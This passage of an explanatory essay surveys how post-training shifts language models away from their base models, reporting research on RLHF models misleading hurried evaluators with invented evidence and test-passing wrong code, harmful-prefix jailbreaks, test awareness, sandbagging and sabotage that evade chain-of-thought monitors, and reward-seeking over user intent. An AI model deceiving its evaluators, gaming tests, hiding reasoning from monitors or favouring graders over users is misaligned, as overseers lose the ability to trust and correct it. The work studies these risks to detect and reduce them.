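A model can also become less reliable in practice if its mistakes become harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

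The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF. After RLHF, the correctness of the responses barely changed in any of the three settings, but people judged them differently.

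| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong responses that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

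In the second setting, readers did worse than chance. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they could also pass every test the evaluators wrote. One program that did so passed only 27% of the problem's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test.

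Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later model's responses, and most of them individually became less accurate. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness during training, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

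The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the question-answering result, because its reward used no human feedback. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, which encourages solutions that pass only simple tests. In defence of this reward, the evaluators themselves wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward correlated with their judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The question-answering result used human preferences, including a general dataset that developers widely use.

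Another limitation is that the readers had too little time to read a whole passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The result applies to people who can't check an answer properly, including many users and preference labellers, but it may not hold for careful reviewers. The models were also small. A more capable model might get most of its extra reward by being right more often, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one. "Mislead" in the title describes the effect on readers and doesn't imply that the model intended it.

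### Training on facts the base model did not know

SFT can cause false answers more directly. Suppose a demonstration gives the birthplace of an obscure chemist, a fact the base model has never seen. Training on it may teach the model that fact, but it may also teach the model to name a plausible town whenever someone asks where an obscure person was born.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it became proportionally more likely to give false answers to other questions. Stopping training early should therefore avoid much of the harm.

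Later studies looked for the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings. The first is that after learning new facts, a model gives the names in those facts a higher probability, even in unrelated contexts. The second is that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses it saw for unfamiliar training examples. If those responses stated facts confidently, the model guesses confidently. If this explanation is right, training on responses that say "I don't know" in such cases should teach the model to admit ignorance. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research supporting a different precaution, fine-tuning mainly on facts the model is already likely to get right.

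These experiments use short factual questions and specially chosen training data, so they don't show how many of a commercial assistant's false answers come from SFT. Post-training as a whole can still make a model more truthful, as the TruthfulQA results for InstructGPT show. GPT-4's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, but its score improved greatly after RLHF.

### Which uses gain and which lose

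Post-training is usually a clear gain for someone who asks a question and reads one answer. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples, they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model 71% of the time. The gain is also clear when a program can check the result, as with the rise from 8% to 44% on competition mathematics.

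A base model can be more reliable when someone uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. As an invented example, suppose a base model and a post-trained model each answer 100 questions with the average accuracies of the six pairs above, 68% for base and 73% for post-trained. The base model is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 35% confident in the other 40, of which 14 are right. The post-trained model is 95% confident in every answer. An expert has time to correct 40 answers.

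| | Errors without an expert | Errors after the expert corrects 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32 | 6 |
| Post-trained model | 27 | about 16 |

Although the post-trained model is better on its own, it is worse as part of this system because the expert can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. If the model were overconfident throughout but still more confident in its right answers, the expert could check the least confident ones first, and most of the disadvantage would disappear. The same concern applies to anyone who uses a model's raw probabilities to label data or make forecasts. They may do better with a base model, or by correcting the probabilities with a method fitted on labelled examples.

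Post-training also does more harm than good when people approve work they have no time to check and the reward came from equally hurried judgements. In a study by Wen and colleagues, readers accepted more of the model's answers after RLHF, although the model was not right more often.

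## What does moving away from pretraining mean for safety?

A base model's output distribution comes largely from human writing, so people have some idea of what it can produce. Reinforcement learning favors responses that score well, and these may be of a kind that people rarely write and nobody has tested for. This is an argument for treating closeness to the base model as a safeguard. But base models also write harmful and deceptive text, and post-training is partly meant to move them away from it.

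### How much a small KL divergence guarantees

Suppose that 0.1% of a reference model's responses to some prompt include a dangerous action, such as deleting a log that records an error. Training raises this share to q and otherwise leaves the responses in the same proportions. The reverse KL is then

q × ln( q / 0.001 ) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q) / 0.999 )

| New share of dangerous responses | KL over the whole response (nats) | Average per token, 500-token response |
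|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.00003 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.006 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 0.014 |

A divergence of 2.8 nats here means the action has become 500 times as common. In the earlier example, the divergence was 8.6 nats even though the model only became more confident in ten tokens it already ranked first, so a harmless change can produce a much larger divergence than a dangerous one. Averaging over prompts makes a dangerous change even harder to see. If the action becomes this common on only one prompt in a thousand, perhaps where nobody seems to be watching, the average divergence is about 0.003 nats.

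Limiting the KL divergence on this prompt to 0.014 nats would keep the dangerous share at or below 1%, but it would also leave little room for useful changes. Looser limits give weak protection even against extremely rare behaviour. A limit of 1 nat would allow an action that began in one response in a billion to reach about 6% of responses, although training would almost never sample something that rare.

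In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting KL divergence from a reference model gives a weaker guarantee as agents become more capable. They use algorithmic information theory to show that this limit doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's actions. Roughly, a predictor that is uncertain about the person has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take, and a capable agent can take those actions with little increase in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues think present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the result is relevant in practice. They propose a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which uncertainty about whether the trusted person would take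 an action counts against taking it.

When developers omit the KL penalty, as Olmo 3's did, any remaining closeness to the starting model comes from other features of training, such as learning from the model's own samples.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

Safety training can leave a model too close to its base model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat models opened with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" in about 96% of cases. Over the text of harmful answers, most of the KL divergence between the two versions was in the first few tokens.

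They then supplied the opening of a refusal and let each model continue.

| Model | Harmful responses, no opening supplied | Harmful responses after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% |

The base models had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so the chat models could pass ordinary safety tests once safety training made the opening of a refusal likely. But the training had changed their predictions for later tokens very little. If a response began by complying, the chat models often kept complying, and their rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

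Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write demonstrations don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so the reward model has almost none to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on the gradients of SFT and DPO. Under its assumptions, a base model already continues a refusal consistently, so the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the update.

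The proposed remedy is to train on recovery examples, in which a response begins badly and then becomes a refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 256 of these, together with ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers. Attacks that supply a harmful opening then worked 3–5% of the time, down from 42–57%. Another kind of attack still succeeded in almost a fifth of cases. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

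Recovery training increased the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers, so in this case the safer model was further from the base model. Other methods show the same pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of training and measures how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text between positions 20 and 100. Its method averaged 9.0 on this measure, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards, reports a high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts, a difference that a single average over both sets would hide.

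Keeping a model close to a reference model can still protect it if the reference is already safe. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model to summarise conversations, a harmless task, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised movement away from the original chat model, mainly on the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 3.2% and the summaries were nearly as good. The penalty worked by keeping the model close to its post-trained version, and therefore away from the base model.

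Llama 2 and the first Gemma models are old, so these percentages don't describe current commercial assistants. Apart from *SAVeR$^2$*, the evidence is also limited to instruction tuning and preference training, and large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks raises other problems.

### Awareness of being tested

Developers rely on tests to find dangerous behaviour before release. If a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

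OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines a part of the reinforcement learning for o3, a reasoning model, that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses whose written reasoning described the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this training, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero in capability tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight in general, which the researchers call metagaming, became more common in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in one scenario it occurred while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

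In one scenario, the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gives a model that favours deployment a reason to do badly. Several measures of test awareness rose during training in this version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment.

Later safety training had mixed results. The table compares the end of the capabilities training with the released o3.

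| Scenario | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be completed | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Incentive to underperform | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the log scenario means that the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or only that it stopped writing about oversight. Metagaming also isn't misbehaviour in itself. In another scenario, it rose during the capabilities training while the rate of misbehaviour ended near where it had started. It was rare in real use, where manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

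Some test awareness appears before reinforcement learning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it at each stage of Olmo 3's training. They used 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activations. This difference gave a direction in activation space that already separated benchmark questions from real conversations in the base model. The separation improved after SFT and stayed about the same after the later stages. Benchmark questions also differ from conversations in subject and wording, so the direction may partly track those differences.

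They also had a language model check responses to an honesty test for any sign of test awareness.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

SFT accounts for most of the rise in the smaller model and about half of it in the larger one. The larger model's further rise at the last stage fits the o3 result, although the two runs differ too much in scale and method to compare directly. The internal direction correlated only weakly with whether a response mentioned a test (below 0.19 in every model studied). Yet adding the evaluation side of the direction to the activations could make such mentions more common. Counting how often models mention tests may therefore miss some of their sensitivity to being tested.

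### Written reasoning that reveals less

Developers use other models to search a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is the extent to which the chain of thought contains the information needed to detect it. Training can reduce monitorability. If only results are rewarded, the model has no incentive to reason in a way people can follow, and rewarding the reasoning itself may train the model to leave out anything incriminating.

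o3 showed signs of the first problem. As training went on, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" appeared more often in its reasoning and more often referred to oversight outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these uses only after extensive manual review, so an automatic search for words like "test" or "grader" would have missed them.

To avoid the second problem, OpenAI tries to keep the graders that assign rewards from seeing the reasoning, but some graders for its recent models saw it by accident. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer from Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

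Monitorability has nevertheless fallen in OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what it writes there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical document, as reporting results both with and without an incentive to evade monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

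OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no hidden messages in the reasoning and judges Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags. Checking the actions alone would help to show whether Astra actually misbehaves less.

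It is also unclear whether post-training caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs the same layers repeatedly. This alarmed several safety experts, mostly because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. But since the architecture changed, comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

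Post-training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that rewards a statistical link between a model's reasoning and its final output, without using a monitor's judgements. It recovered useful signals in models whose reasoning was compressed, models that evaded monitors and models that had learned from synthetic documents to obscure their reasoning. Researchers had deliberately given these models their faults, so the paper doesn't show whether the method works on faults that arise by themselves. If it does, monitorability will depend more on what developers train for than on how far the model has moved from pretraining.

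### Measuring reward-seeking

A model can produce the right output because it serves the user or because a grader would reward it, and it is often hard to tell which from the output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the two motives lead to different answers. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint from a capabilities run reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

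Reading the reasoning isn't a dependable way to find this, because a model may respond to what it has learned about graders without writing about them. Claims placed in the prompt are unreliable too, since models can treat them with suspicion. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, therefore change what the model has learned:

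1. They choose two incompatible features of an answer, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python.
2. They write synthetic articles, papers and textbook passages in which graders reward the first feature and the company's leadership prefers the second.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary tasks that mention neither preference, and compare how often each feature appears.

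The measure is

grader gap = share with the feature when the grader rewards it and leadership opposes it − share with the feature when the grader opposes it and leadership prefers it

If the first copy uses the feature in 70% of answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. If the figures are 20% and 80%, the gap is −60 and the model is following the leadership. Using two copies matters because one set of documents might make a feature more common just by mentioning it often.

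The researchers applied this to checkpoints from an o3 capabilities run without safety training. The grader gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed closer to zero, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. In one test, completing the task required the model to break a promise not to use a restricted tool. The model's honesty depended much more on what the documents had taught it about the grader at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

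The researchers checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Other versions were trained to defer to users, graders or the company's leadership, and on a set of short Python tasks, each showed the largest gap for the intended authority. The original model had a positive gap without being deliberately trained to cheat, so the change between checkpoints is more informative than any single value.

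*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* provides similar evidence, finding that a model increasingly favours hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities training. But these results cover few training runs, and the main run had no safety training, so they don't show how much a released assistant seeks reward. A reader's comment under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* also suggests that the method may work partly because no developer has yet used it as a training signal. If one did, models might learn to discount the documents it uses.

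Reward-seeking matters for the debate about closeness to the pretrained model because a reward-seeking model could have an ordinary output distribution. A model that does what the grader rewards and one that does what the user wants have almost no KL divergence between them on prompts where the grader and user agree. Measuring divergence reveals the difference only if the test includes prompts where the grader and user conflict.

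### The case for leaving the base distribution

The base models in Qi and colleagues' study complied with most of the harmful requests. A policy with zero KL divergence from either would do the same, so staying close to the reference model doesn't protect against faults it already has. Base models also learn from fiction and argument about dangerous machines. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This goal is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training would have rewarded it. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of malign AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding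 descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a more general reason not to fear distance from pretraining for its own sake. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The assistant's behaviour then follows from that character's traits. They present this as an older idea that they have named and organised.

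On this account, training could change a model's outputs a lot and still leave every sentence one that the base model could have written in the same role. Suppose a careful assistant makes up 1% of the mixture of characters that a base model would draw on in some conversation. If training only raises that share to 100%, the reverse KL can't exceed ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, however long the conversation is.

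The best evidence for the idea comes from how training generalises. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. Marks and colleagues explain that writing it unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests an obedient one. They also point out that models mostly reuse internal features from pretraining. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

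If post-training mainly selects a character the model learned in pretraining, the model could still be unsafe because that character may be a bad one. But its failures will probably resemble human faults such as ambition or resentment, which researchers know how to look for. A policy shaped mainly by reward could fail in less familiar ways.

### Predictions that separate the two views

The persona account and the worry about reward optimisation lead to different expectations.

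| Observation | If training mainly selects a character | If training mainly builds behaviour around reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL per token over a long response | Falls once the character is clear | Can stay high wherever reward depends on the text |
| Traits that accompany a new fault | Those of a person who would have that fault | Only those that help to earn reward |
| Effect of asking for the behaviour in the training prompt | Large, because it implies a different character | Small, if the reward stays the same |
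| Internal features | Mostly from pretraining | A growing share of new ones |
| Effect of changing only what the model has learned about graders | Small, unless the character cares about grades | Grows as reinforcement learning continues |

The results divide roughly by type of training. For chat models, Lin and colleagues found that KL falls as a response goes on, which fits selection. For reasoning models, Li, Yang and colleagues found that disagreement with smaller base models rose again later in the response, which fits less well. When fine-tuning on bad examples causes emergent misalignment, other malicious traits appear with it, as selection predicts. Yet Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no malicious character in o3's reasoning during capabilities training, even in scenarios where it often misbehaved, and the model showed no misalignment in their tests for emergent misalignment. The growing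 grader gap also comes from capabilities training.

This doesn't refute the persona account for reinforcement learning, because its supporters can reply that a keen exam candidate is a character too. Their reply would be stronger if they also made a prediction, for example that a reward-seeking model should show a candidate's other habits on tasks with no grader. Without a prediction, almost any behaviour could be attributed to some persona.

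An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's replies. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one it avoids, then let the model finish the user's sentence. In one example, it chose the side leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Its base model gave the two sides about equal probability across variants of the test. A model that only predicted the user's next word should have no such preference. The Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, or the underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

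Marks and colleagues also describe a mechanism between the two views. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who lies, or it might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case no character is dishonest, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. Auditing the Assistant's personality would not reveal this, because the problem is in how the model chooses between characters.

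They are unsure how complete their account is. They expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning will make post-trained models less like their base models and make training more likely to create goals that belong to no character. They did not notice the account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition. A proper test would measure the grader gap, the share of new features and the response to changed training prompts at successive checkpoints of one long run.
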